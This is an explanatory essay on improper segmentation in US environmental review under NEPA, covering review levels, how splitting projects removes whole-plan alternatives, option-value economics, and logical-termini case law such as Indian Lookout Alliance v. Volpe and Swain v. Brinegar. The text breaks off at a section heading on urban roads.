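# Segmentation in Environmental Review: Splitting Projects, Losing Alternatives, and the Parallel with AI-Drafted Plans

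## Environmental review and the unit it examines

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 United States statute, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects and alternatives before they act. It applies to over 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). For each review, someone has to decide which works belong to the project under study and which can be left for later.

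Segmentation, which lawyers also call piecemealing, is the division of one project into pieces that agencies review and approve separately. Some division is harmless, and some is unavoidable because nobody can review everything at once. The law forbids "improper segmentation" because much of what a review contains depends on the project's boundary.

### What an agency must study

The core duty under the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended to July 2025, is in section 102(2)(C). An agency that proposes a "major Federal action" with significant effects on the human environment must write a detailed environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS must cover the action's reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, any irreversible commitment of federal resources, and "a reasonable range of alternatives". These alternatives must be technically and economically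 feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. The agency must also study taking no action, including any environmental harm that would result.

Two definitions govern when the duty arises. A major federal action is one that the agency determines is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility, so a private project with little or no federal funding may not qualify. A proposal exists only once the agency has a goal, is actively preparing to choose among ways of reaching it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects.

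The Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026) define an action more concretely as a highway, transit or railroad project proposed for the department's funding. An action can also be a permit or a change in access control. The department's rule now applies on its own because the White House council that issued government-wide NEPA regulations withdrew them in 2025. The definition sets no minimum length for a road project.

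### Three levels of review

Few actions get a full EIS. What sorts them is the significance of the effects that the agency expects.

| Level | When it applies | Page limit in the act | Deadline in the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | None | None |
| Environmental assessment (EA) | No significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, or the significance is unknown, and no exclusion fits | 75 pages | 1 year |
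| EIS | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinary complexity | 2 years |

The page limits exclude citations and appendices, and an agency that cannot meet a deadline may extend it. An EA leads either to a finding of no significant impact, in which case the agency does not need an EIS, or to a decision to prepare an EIS.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* reports that categorical exclusions cover the vast majority of actions that need NEPA compliance. These actions are still subject to NEPA, as the Service notes elsewhere. The agency has to consider whether something unusual about the site calls for a closer look.

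Under Department of Transportation rules, for example, a new controlled-access freeway normally needs an EIS, and so does a highway of four or more lanes on a new location. Repairs to existing railway track that do not change its character fall under an exclusion. A highway or transit project can also qualify for an exclusion if it receives less than $6 million in federal funds, or if it costs less than $35 million in total and federal funds make up less than 15 per cent of that.

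Even when an EIS is not required, Section 102(2)(H) requires agencies to study alternatives for any proposal that involves unresolved conflicts over the use of available resources. *Project Environmental Analysis*, an older legal digest from the Transportation Research Board, describes this duty (under an earlier paragraph number) as independent of the EIS. Still, an EA is by statute a "concise public document", and it has much less room than an EIS for comparing plans.

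### A duty to look before deciding

NEPA is a procedural statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* recounts that the courts settled early on that it has two aims: agencies must consider the environmental impacts of their proposals, and they must inform the public that they have done so. An agency that has done both may still choose the more harmful option. The legal handbook chapter *Judicial Review* quotes the usual formula that the act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. The process does change decisions, though. *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026), from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), refers to many instances in which information about a project's design and its potential alternatives affected what an agency did.

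The boundary of a review matters because NEPA does not require any particular outcome. Its value lies in what it lets officials and the public see and compare, so a review that leaves out the best option fails to provide the law's main benefit.

NEPA lets a project's sponsor petition a court when an agency misses a deadline for an EA or EIS, but it has no broad provision for challenges in court. Opponents of a project therefore usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, and ask a court to set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence before it, and does not decide afresh what the agency should have done. In May 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle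 County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies, including on where one project ends and another begins. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) notes that precedents calling for a "searching and careful" review still stand.

### Why the boundary governs the rest

An environmental review examines the proposed action's effects, their significance, and the alternatives to the action, so how an agency defines the action largely determines what the review can find. Zeeh (2026) reports in *NEPA Declawed*, a case note on *Seven County*, that the Court called the "proposed action" the textual focus of NEPA and tied it to "the project at hand".

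Suppose two cities lie thirty miles apart, traffic between them is growing, and a highway department proposes to widen the two miles of road nearest the first city. The reviewer counts the houses and trees along those two miles and asks whether their loss is significant. The alternatives are a different junction, a bus lane, or a narrower widening. A railway between the cities may be feasible, and it may be the better choice over the whole thirty miles, but it does not meet the need for more capacity on this stretch of road, and a two-mile railway would be useless. The no-action alternative also covers only those two miles, so the review does not consider whether to leave the whole corridor alone.

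The railway is a whole-plan alternative, an option that a reviewer can choose only when reviewing the entire plan. Even a careful and honest reviewer of the two-mile road cannot choose it.

The law limits the size of the unit for both single projects and statewide systems. TRB describes *Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska v. Ray*, a 1980 case about a private power line about 75 miles long. The line needed a federal permit only where it crossed a river, a stretch of 1.25 miles, or less than two per cent of its length. The court held that federal control over the crossing did not turn the whole line into a federal action. In *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (1973), the court refused to require an EIS on an entire state highway system of 1,878 miles. It reasoned that planning on that scale is flexible and long-range, and that an EIS would set off disputes over road locations that the state had not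 yet fixed.

Congress went further and exempted federal decisions on state and regional transportation plans from NEPA, and the Department of Transportation's rule also leaves the preparation of a regional plan outside review. A region's choice between road and rail is likely to be most open while planners are still drafting the regional plan, when NEPA does not apply. By the time an individual project reaches NEPA review, planners may already have made that choice. The rule does allow the later review to use planners' work, including their screening of alternatives, but that helps only if the planners seriously considered rail.

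### Segmentation and its two harms

Kranz and Perls describe unlawful segmentation as an agency dividing one project into smaller ones "to artificially minimize the anticipated environmental effects". The Federal Highway Administration's *The Development of Logical Project Termini* (1993), a guidance paper for road planners, instead describes the problem as a study that discusses the transportation need and environmental issues for only one segment when the need extends along a whole corridor. The two descriptions overlap but point to different harms.

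Kranz and Perls are concerned that splitting a project can keep each part below the threshold of significance. A hypothetical road that destroys sixty acres of wetland would require an EIS. If it were split into twelve contracts that destroyed five acres each, every contract might pass with an EA and a finding of no significant impact, and all sixty acres would be lost without an EIS. Projects can also be split to get under cost thresholds. A $66 million road with a 10 per cent federal share is too expensive for the exclusion for limited federal funding, on either of its two tests, but two halves at $33 million each would pass both. On paper, the Department of Transportation prohibits this, because its conditions against segmentation apply to categorical exclusions as well as to EAs and EISs.

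The other harm is the loss of alternatives to the whole plan, which more thorough review of each piece does not prevent. If the department widened the thirty-mile corridor in fifteen two-mile projects, each with its own full EIS, no project would fall below the threshold, and a reader could total every affected house and acre from the fifteen documents. But none of the documents would include the railway, and fifteen sensible approvals can add up to a plan worse than the railway.

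The threshold problem can also occur with hardly any loss of alternatives. If ten old culverts on one river all need replacing where they stand, ten separate approvals may hide a significant total load of sediment, but there was never a very different plan for them to displace. Adding up the effects solves the culvert problem but doesn't help with the corridor, where someone has to compare plans for the full thirty miles before the first two-mile approval.

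The highway rule seems to have been aimed at the corridor case from early on. As the Federal Highway Administration quoted it in 1993, its stated purposes were to ensure "meaningful evaluation of alternatives" and to avoid commitments to improvements before they are fully evaluated. Neither purpose refers to the threshold for an EIS.

### Narrow purposes and innocent causes

A narrow statement of purpose can also exclude the railway, even when the project is not segmented. Suppose the department reviews all thirty miles in a single EIS but states its purpose as adding two lanes to the highway. The review covers the project's full effects, but alternatives must meet the proposal's purpose and need, so the railway is excluded. Restating the purpose as moving people between the two cities would bring the railway back in. The reviewer of a two-mile segment cannot fix the problem this way, because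 the railway fails even the purpose of "moving people through these two miles," which is about as broad as a purpose can be for a project of that size. In practice, the two faults will often occur together, because a short segment tends to have a narrow purpose.

An agency can segment a project without trying to evade anything, though the word "artificially" in Kranz and Perls' description suggests a scheme, and there may well be schemes. The Federal Highway Administration thought that the end points of most highway projects would be obvious. Where they were not, it cautioned planners against choosing them according to "what is programmed as short range improvements", meaning the next few years' construction budget. A department with money for two miles will naturally define a two-mile project. The guidance recommends reviewing related improvements as one project and then building them in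 stages as funds allow.

One of its worked examples is US 26, a road on the edge of a growing city, where the section nearest the city is congested and there may be no money for the rest. The agency was willing to let the near section go ahead alone, on conditions. But it warned against building that section as a "loaded gun" that would force a later extension through land with special legal protection, such as public parks, when another route could have avoided it. An engineer can cause this unintentionally by widening the most congested section first.

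Jurisdiction can have the same effect as a budget. In the power-line case, the federal agency had authority only over the river crossing, so the project it reviewed was 1.25 miles long.

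## How separate approvals can remove the better plan

A budget or a jurisdiction can shrink the project under review without anyone meaning harm. The better plan can then disappear even though every reviewer does the job properly. The argument for this has three premises:

- Some options, like the railway between the two cities, exist only for the whole plan.
- Each finished piece lowers the cost of completing the plan it belongs to, and usually does little for the rival plans.
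- Each reviewer compares only the options for the piece in hand.

When all three conditions hold, a series of reasonable approvals can produce a plan that would have lost to a rival if anyone had compared the two at the start. The result may still be the best plan, by luck or because whoever drew up the first piece chose well, but nobody has checked.

### Two routes and four segments

Suppose a region needs one road between two towns, and two possible routes would carry traffic equally well. Route West costs 100 to build and causes 60 in damage to wetland and farms. Route East costs 110 and causes 20 in damage. Damage here is in the same units as money, which is rarely possible in real reviews, so the two figures can be added. The total is 160 for West and 130 for East, so East is better by 30.

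Now the highway department splits West into four segments that cost 25 each. The first three do damage of 5 each, and the last, which crosses the wetland, does damage of 45. The department builds them in that order. The table shows the remaining cost plus the remaining damage as the work proceeds.

| Segments of West finished | Still to come on West | Still to come if the region switches to East | Better choice from here |
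|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 130 | East |
| One | 130 | 130 | Level |
| Two | 100 | 130 | West |
| Three | 70 | 130 | West |

The document given to the reviewer of the first segment compares the segment as designed, perhaps a narrower version, and no segment. Anyone who accepts that the region needs a road will see an ordinary price and little damage, and will approve. But this approval does all the harm, because once the segment exists, the region's total cost will be 160 whichever route it takes, and East's advantage of 30 is gone. The next approval puts West ahead.

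By the third review, even someone with full authority to reopen the whole corridor should continue with West. The money and damage still to come total 100 for West and 130 for East. This comparison leaves out the 60 already incurred, so it avoids the sunk-cost fallacy, the error of treating money that nobody can get back as a reason to continue. Switching to East because it was originally the better plan would bring the region's total to 190.

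How long the better plan remains the better choice depends on its original lead. East's lead shrinks by whatever the region spends on West and could not recover or reuse on East, and East stops being the better choice once that loss exceeds its original lead. If East had started 80 ahead, it would still have been the right choice after two segments of West. A region can lose the better plan most easily when the plan's original lead is small, though it also loses less in that case.

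The same split also keeps each segment of West below the threshold of significance. If damage becomes significant at 50, the full route needs an EIS because its damage is 60, and that EIS should include East among its alternatives. No single segment reaches 50, not even the one through the wetland, so each can pass with an EA.

Keeping a running total would not lead the agency to choose East. The total goes 5, 10, 15 and then 60, so it crosses the threshold only at the wetland. By then, finishing West costs 70 and switching to East costs 130. The agency would then write its full study, and a good study would recommend finishing West.

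The order of construction also matters. If the department built the wetland segment first, it would spend 70 of West's total cost, and finishing West would then cost 90, against 130 for East. This would commit the region to West sooner, but the first reviewer would also see the worst damage and may well ask whether the road could go somewhere else. Starting with the easy segments gives reviewers no such warning, and the department has sensible reasons to do so, since those segments are quick to design and unlikely to draw a lawsuit.

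### Kahn's railway and Odum's marshes

Economists had described the problem of narrow comparisons before Congress passed NEPA. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, Alfred Kahn (1966) used the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story. The train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

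Many residents valued having a train available when the roads were bad, but they could only pay for individual trips. Suppose a thousand of them would each have paid $30 a year to keep the line available, and the line lost $20,000 a year. Keeping it would have been worth the money, but nobody ever offered them that choice.

Kahn's general claim, quoted by Futility Closet, is that if a hundred consumers each choose x, the market makes a decision X equal to 100x, which those same consumers might have rejected in a direct vote. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people choose.

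*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as hundreds of small tracts were converted. Nobody had planned the overall loss. In Odum's account, the large decision occurs "post hoc", as an accumulation of small ones, and the central question never reaches the higher levels of government that could have answered it.

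Both cases rest on a claim about what people would have chosen, for which there is little evidence. Odum writes that the public would probably have supported preserving the marshes, and that most of Ithaca's inhabitants would have preferred to keep the train. But he cites no poll and no estimate of what anyone would have paid, and people can be dismayed by a closure they would not have paid to prevent. The logic of Kahn's argument still holds, because it requires only that a series of small choices can lead to a different outcome than one large choice would.

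The marshes also differ from Route West in a way that matters for remedies. Draining one tract does not obviously make the next one cheaper to drain, and an official who notices the problem halfway through can still protect the remaining half, whereas an official who notices it halfway through Route West should finish the road. The Florida Everglades, another of Odum's cases, are more like Route West. People there added drainage canals, roadways, retirement villages and wells for Miami, one at a time. Less surface water reached the national park, droughts had worse effects and fires burned hotter. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse this, presumably in part because people had come to depend on what they had built.

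Odum proposed strengthening the agencies that can see the whole, though he had little confidence in this remedy. He wrote that such agencies get caught in their own red tape and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and that politicians find a single tract easier to handle than a land-use plan. Living Economics, a website that summarises Kahn, draws the similar lesson that people need to see the full range of alternatives in one large bundle, which only government can offer and often doesn't.

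A highway department is in a better position than Ithaca's travellers. Each traveller controlled only his or her own trips, and none of them could have asked the rest whether to keep the train service. One department may well approve all four segments of West, and it can compare the routes before it approves any.

### The case for stages

Deciding everything at the start may still be unwise. Planners usually know least then, and a sponsor who commits to a whole project on the first day gives up the chance to stop. Defenders of step-by-step approval can cite respectable economic research in which stages preserve options.

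Suppose a project costs 100 and will yield either 180 or 40, with equal chance. The average yield is 110, so committing now has an expected net gain of 10. A pilot costing 10 would reveal the yield in advance. If the yield is 180, the sponsor builds and gains 80. If it is 40, the sponsor stops and avoids losing 60. The expected gain is 40 before the cost of the pilot and 30 after it, which is three times the expected gain from committing now.

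The theory behind this dates from two 1974 papers. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of natural land. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

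Arrow and Fisher's term for what such planners leave out is quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the original model in a simple form. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later, development is permanent, and at the start of the later period the owner learns how much development (D) and preservation (P) are worth. With E for the expected value, the option value is

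E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The left-hand term is the average result for an owner who waits, learns, and takes the better option in each case. The right-hand term is the average result for an owner who chooses the option with the better average before learning anything. The difference can never be negative, because an owner who waits can still make the choice they would have made without waiting. In the pilot example, building gives 80 or −60 and not building gives 0. The left-hand term is 40 and the right-hand term is 10, so the information is worth 30 before the sponsor pays for the pilot. Fisher conceded that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had just used the averages.

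The original theory, though, supports waiting, so a defender of Route West cannot simply rely on it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. The OECD's chapter gives the example of a forest whose conservation value is unknown. If the value turns out to be high, preserving the forest yields 320 over two periods, while waiting and then clearing it yields 140. If the value is low, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it later still yields 140. A planner who waits can choose the better option once the value is known, but clearing the forest at once rules out the 320. In this model, building the first segment of West is the irreversible act that a planner should postpone.

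Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the development itself can produce the information, and accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. The pilot provides dependent learning if it is a small version of the project, but not if it is a survey.

The theory also allows a planner to build now if the gains are large enough to outweigh the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later concluded that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

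It is unclear how much the value of waiting matters in practice, and the OECD found few estimates. Bulte and colleagues (2002) calculated that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued another year in which to learn at more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. These two studies, a land-use model and a small survey of stated preferences, do not establish a general figure.

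Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, sees an implicit understanding of option value in NEPA's emphasis on irreversibility. For example, the statute requires agencies to report irreversible commitments of federal resources in an EIS.

### Telling a pilot from a first segment

A pilot and the first segment of West are both small, cheap steps, and approving either one doesn't require approving the rest. They differ in whether the step informs the next decision, whether it is reversible, and whether rival plans can reuse it.

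Building part of a project can sometimes provide information about whether to continue. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil exploration off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the oil is there. They thought such cases were unrepresentative, because the main uncertainty in most disputes over development concerns environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which scientists can study without any building. On Route West, the deciding fact is the damage of 45 at the far end. Building three segments would reveal nothing about that damage, but an ecologist could survey the wetland before work begins.

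It also matters how much must be built before the project yields useful information. A single exploratory well can test an oil field while leaving most of it untouched. But if demand for a road becomes clear only when three quarters of it is open, that information comes too late to affect the choice of route.

Reversal is usually a matter of degree. The OECD notes that a forest cleared for farming may grow back, though with a different ecology. Suppose the region could recover half of what it had put into West by reselling land and restoring habitat. After two segments it would get back 30 of the 60, and switching to East would cost a net 100, exactly as much as finishing West. Partial recovery therefore delays the loss of East by one segment. Full recovery would prevent that loss, but it is rare for construction. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) treats most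 investment spending as largely irreversible, because a firm cannot simply take its money back.

A permanent step need not hurt the better plan if both plans can reuse it. If the first segment were a bridge out of town that both routes needed, building it would cut the remaining cost of West to 130 and of East to 100. East would still be 30 cheaper, and the department could build the bridge while it studied the rest. Conversely, a step can favour one plan without destroying anything. *The irreversibility effect in the choice among large projects* examines projects that a builder can carry out only one after another. Today's choice changes the returns on later projects, which makes it much like an irreversible one. Courts call a legal version of this problem foreclosure.

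Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility generally favours starting on a smaller scale, but that a fixed cost for each later enlargement can remove or reverse that advantage. A road builder, for example, pays such a cost each time it brings crews and machinery back to extend the road.

Many real first segments meet one condition but fail another. Suppose nobody knows whether the two towns need a new road. A finished road by either route is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, and a partial road is worth nothing. Opening one segment would reveal the demand, and so would a trial bus service costing 10. Like West, East can be built in four parts, each costing 32.5 including damage. The table shows the net result of each approach.

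| Approach | If the road is needed | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to all of East now | 70 | −130 | −30 |
| Build one segment of West, then decide | 40 | −30 | 5 |
| Build one segment of East, then decide | 70 | −32.5 | 18.75 |
| Run the bus trial, then decide | 60 | −10 | 25 |

Committing to East, the better route, all at once is the worst of the four options, so the defenders of stages are right that deciding on a whole plan at once can be a mistake. But a department that tests demand by building a segment of West gives up most of what it could have gained, because having that segment also biases the choice of route toward West. Comparing the routes first and then building East in stages, which is close to what lawyers call tiering, is better. The bus trial is better still, because the buses can run before anyone has chosen a route, and the department can sell them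 if the passengers do not come.

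## Logical termini: where a road project may begin and end

A department that wants to compare routes before it builds has to decide how much road to compare. Unlike a dam or a bridge, a road has no obvious edges, because it joins other roads at each end and those roads join others. A reviewer who followed every connection would eventually have to study the whole country's road network. Judge Gibson had this difficulty in mind when he called a major highway system an "octopus of concrete and asphalt ribbons" in *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (1973), the case in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to require one EIS for Iowa's entire highway plan.

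States also had financial reasons to divide their roads into segments. Congress distributed federal highway money among the states by formula, and once officials approved a project, the state could spend the money committed to it on nothing else. A state that sought approval for a whole freeway could therefore tie up its share years before it needed the money. Gibson listed the main considerations in dividing a road as length, similarity of construction, cost and available funds, none of which ensures that a segment ends at a sensible place.

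Courts and highway officials needed a unit of review larger than one year's contract and smaller than the highway network. They settled on a stretch of road between "logical termini", or rational end points.

### The rule and its earlier versions

The current rule is in title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, at section 771.111(f). As the Department of Transportation finalised it on 1 September 2026, every action that goes through NEPA review must meet three conditions:

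- It must "connect logical termini" and be long enough "to address environmental matters on a broad scope".
- It must have independent utility or significance, which means that it is usable and worth its cost "even if no additional transportation improvements in the area are made".
- It must "not restrict consideration of alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable transportation improvements".

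These conditions match, word for word, those the Federal Highway Administration quoted in its 1993 guidance. The sentence introducing them no longer states the rule's purposes, which included the meaningful evaluation of alternatives. It now applies the conditions to categorical exclusions, EAs and EISs, where it once applied them to each EIS or finding of no significant impact.

Adding categorical exclusions matters because most actions fall under one. Dropping the purposes may matter too, because opponents of a road could once cite the comparison of alternatives as a stated reason for all three conditions and can now cite only the third condition.

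The wider coverage probably predates the recent overhaul of the regulations. The Department of Transportation's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2025), the interim version of the 2026 rule, has the same wording, and its detailed list of changes does not include paragraph (f).

Still older versions called for longer sections of road. A 1972 federal highway memorandum, quoted by Gibson, said the section in an EIS should be "as long as practicable" and listed "major crossroads, population centers, major traffic generators, or similar major highway control elements" as examples of acceptable end points. A later version appears in a court opinion about another Iowa freeway, published in the Environmental Law Reporter (1978). Under that version, agencies were to study the total length between logical termini even if they proposed to build only a short part of it.

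The present rule requires only "sufficient length". In effect, planners no longer have to explain why they could not study a longer section, but they must show that the one they chose is long enough.

### End points for the road and for the review

The Federal Highway Administration defines logical termini as rational end points for a transportation improvement and for a review of its environmental impacts. The two sets of end points can differ, and the review often covers a wider area than the construction. Planners have usually ended projects at places that generate a lot of traffic, especially intersecting roads, because traffic generally determines the size and type of road they propose. For example, if much of the traffic turns off at an intersection, the road beyond it may not need four lanes.

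One of the agency's worked examples is a new interchange on a highway at the edge of a growing city. The interchange meets two local roads, Kellogg Road and Drury Road, but the project's limits may need to be farther out because traffic continues along both roads and may overload them. Drury Road had room for the extra cars, so the eastern limit could be its junction with Coleman Street. Kellogg Road was too small for the added traffic, so the western limit had to move out to Chris Road, which had enough capacity.

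So the planner follows the traffic until it reaches a road that can absorb it. The agency's reason was that delay can eliminate options. A planner who considers the overload now may be able to design around it, but later the only choice may be to widen both roads and displace the people who live along them. The agency thought the review should cover the effects of congestion on Kellogg Road even if the sponsor decided not to upgrade it.

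A badly chosen end point can also distort a comparison between two alternatives. In another example, a new road can join I-17 at point A for $50 million, or further east at point B for $63 million. Most of the traffic goes to or from the east, and I-17 has four lanes between A and B but six beyond B. If the cheaper road overloads the four-lane stretch, that stretch will need widening, and the $13 million saving may disappear. The agency therefore wanted the analysis of both alternatives to extend to B. A citizens' group had suggested the cheaper road in the hope of saving homes, so a wider review does not always favour a project's opponents.

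Safety work is the main exception. A proposal to correct dangerous geometry on US 22, a rural two-lane road, covered a stretch with no junction at one end. The agency accepted this and said that almost any end points would do for a safety project, including political boundaries. The need to correct a dangerous bend doesn't depend on conditions beyond the county line. But the other two conditions still apply, because straightening one bend could restrict the choice of alignment for larger works next to it.

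The US 26 example, the source of the agency's "loaded gun" warning, shows a weakness in the test. The proposed widening runs between two intersecting roads, so its end points look reasonable. The agency said it could be built alone, even if the whole corridor needed work, as long as it was useful by itself and did not immediately force improvements in the mountains beyond. The agency thought it "prudent" to study the whole corridor if the rest might soon be improved on a different alignment, but it saw no legal duty to do so as long as the project met all three conditions. The two-mile widening on the thirty-mile corridor between two cities could pass in the same way if it ran between two major junctions, and its review would still leave out the railway.

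Some judges have been stricter about where a review may end. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Mountain Club v. Brinegar* (1975) summarises a trial court's decision on six miles of interstate highway in New Hampshire and Vermont. The EIS did not consider Franconia Notch State Park, 13 miles to the south, where the new segment would increase traffic and the pressure to complete Interstate 93 through the Notch. The court found the EIS inadequate and held that logical termini and independent utility were not "talismans" that could cut off the natural scope of a review. This was one trial court's decision, made long before *Seven County*, and a judge who follows the Supreme Court's instruction to defer may be less willing to fault an EIS for omitting a park 13 miles away.

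### Fourteen miles to a county line

Judge Stuart, the trial judge in the Iowa case, *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (S.D. Iowa 1972), observed that the reasons for dividing a road for financing or construction contracts may have nothing to do with its environmental impact. A budget is therefore a poor basis for deciding where a project ends. The Federal Highway Administration later advised studying related improvements together and building them as money allows, which follows the same logic.

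Iowa's proposed Freeway 518 was 272 miles long. The state had made the Johnson County part, a stretch of about 14 miles running past Iowa City, into a project, split it into two halves, and written an EIS for only the northern half. Local residents and environmental groups were worried about Indian Lookout, a line of wooded bluffs about three miles long near where the halves met. The northern half would cross one end of the bluffs, an interchange would lie against them, and the southern half would cut through them.

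Stuart reasoned that building the interchange, or the southern half up to it, would settle the approximate route of the rest. An EIS should therefore cover any area where building one segment might force the state to build another. He stopped work until the state had studied all 14 miles. He did not require an EIS for the whole freeway, which he regarded as a tentative plan for the next twenty years or more.

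He drew on a 1971 case about a road in San Antonio, Texas, decided under a separate law that protects parks. Officials had divided the road into three segments, with the two outer ones stopping at the edge of a public park, and argued that neither of those took any parkland. The Fifth Circuit held, without needing to find bad faith, that building both outer segments would make the destruction of parkland inevitable, or at least severely limit the alternatives.

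In the Iowa appeal, the Eighth Circuit decided that even a 14-mile segment was too short. The northern end, Interstate 80, was plainly a major terminus. The southern end was the Johnson County line, where the freeway would meet its next planned section and drivers would still need a road beyond it. In the court's view, a segment had independent utility only if it ended at existing major highways or cities. The court held that the 14 miles had no independent utility, since the state was already committed to the extension.

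The court ordered the state to extend the study about 22 miles farther south, to where the freeway would meet the existing US 218. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (1973) describes the result as a 36-mile link between two major highways. The court gave its distances as approximate because it had no map of the extension.

The new southern end was a compromise that Gibson called "not entirely satisfactory", but traffic could continue on the old road there even if Iowa built no more of the freeway. He also wrote that if a proposal's major objective is to connect two cities, those cities should set the scope of the EIS. The same reasoning, applied strictly, might have required an EIS for all 272 miles of the freeway planned from the Missouri line to the Minnesota line. The court required far less because plans for the rest were uncertain and it did not want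 to halt road building while the state studied them.

No court tried to set a minimum mileage. Gibson quoted a Connecticut trial court that had rejected a 3.1-mile segment in 1972 and asked whether the chosen length allowed officials to consider alternatives, "both whether and where to build". This is probably the most useful version of the test for anyone concerned with whole-plan alternatives, because it starts from the choice the review is supposed to inform. A short road can also fail the test. In *Patterson v. Exon* (1976), as reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, a Nebraska court stopped the rebuilding of 4.1 miles of an 11-mile unpaved road through a wooded recreation area. The court disagreed with federal officials' decision that the work needed no EIS, and also found that the segment lacked logical termini and independent utility.

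### A finished stretch in the middle

Unlike the Iowa case, the Seventh Circuit's *Swain v. Brinegar* (1976) involved a contested end point where road had already been built. Illinois planned a 42-mile freeway between Peoria and Lincoln and wrote an EIS for the southern 15 miles. That segment ran from an interstate near Lincoln to open country, where it would join 3½ miles of freeway that the state had finished. The plaintiffs owned a 440-acre farm, part of it in the road's path.

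The EIS considered upgrading the existing highway, building on a new alignment, and building nothing. The court thought the EIS would have been adequate for a 15-mile road, but the proposed federal action was the whole freeway, so the EIS was too narrow.

Judge Cummings, writing for the majority, recognised both of segmentation's harms. Where the first piece fixes the route of the next, he wrote, the EIS for the extension is "no more than a formal task". He asked three questions:

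1. Would the segment have substantial utility without any later expansion?
2. Would building it foreclose significant alternative routes for an extension?
3. If it belonged to a larger plan, was that plan concrete enough that the state would very probably carry it all out in the near future?

Because of the third question, the court required a study of the 42-mile Peoria–Lincoln freeway but not of the 1,800-mile state system it belonged to. Officials had sought or would seek federal money for the entire freeway, while the larger system was still "visionary". None of the regulation's three conditions directly matches this question, though the third covers only "reasonably foreseeable" improvements.

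Cummings treated logical termini as evidence on the first question in this list rather than as a separate question, although he had included them among the features that earlier courts looked for. He found that the 15-mile segment had no utility of its own because its northern end was not near any major crossroads, town or source of traffic.

Three of the seven judges dissented because of the finished stretch, which had cost more than $7.1 million. Judge Tone argued that nobody would sensibly build a duplicate nearby, so any freeway between Peoria and Lincoln would use it, and the agency could reasonably treat it as a fixed point and end the review there. He added that a study of all 42 miles was very unlikely to stop the freeway, because if the need for it justified taking 700 acres of farmland for the southern part, it would also justify taking land for the rest.

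Tone was probably right about what to build next. His argument resembles the case for finishing Route West after two segments. As a rule about end points, though, it would let a department make a point a terminus by building a road to it, and then use the first piece of a badly chosen route to justify a narrow review of the second. The majority rejected the finished stretch as a terminus because it found "merely nearby points in the country" at either end.

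The state had by then prepared a separate EIS for the northern part. The majority would not accept the two documents in place of a single study, because neither considered the freeway's overall effects. But the majority asked only for a supplement on those effects, which it expected to take little extra work. With 3½ miles already in place, the supplement was unlikely to lead to a different route.

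The Second Circuit was less demanding. A 1976 comment in the Environmental Law Reporter contrasted *Swain* with that court's approval of an EIS that covered one segment of a larger highway upgrade.

### Segments that passed

Agencies sometimes win these cases. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Lange v. Brinegar* (1980) reports that the Ninth Circuit found it proper to segment an interstate highway in Washington State and upheld the denial of an injunction against the project.

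An earlier decision from the same court, *Daly v. Volpe*, better illustrates a sound segment. The plaintiffs challenged about seven miles of Interstate 90 near Seattle. According to the opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the segment would bypass the town of North Bend, highway officials had been planning it since the early 1950s, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its EIS. The Seventh Circuit saw no conflict with its own ruling in *Swain*, because the North Bend segment had independent utility and met several of the criteria in the 1972 memorandum.

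The North Bend segment was less than half as long as the one that failed in Illinois. A short bypass can still make sense because it leaves the old road on one side of a town and rejoins it on the other, so through traffic benefits even if nobody improves the road beyond it.

### The city, where every junction will do
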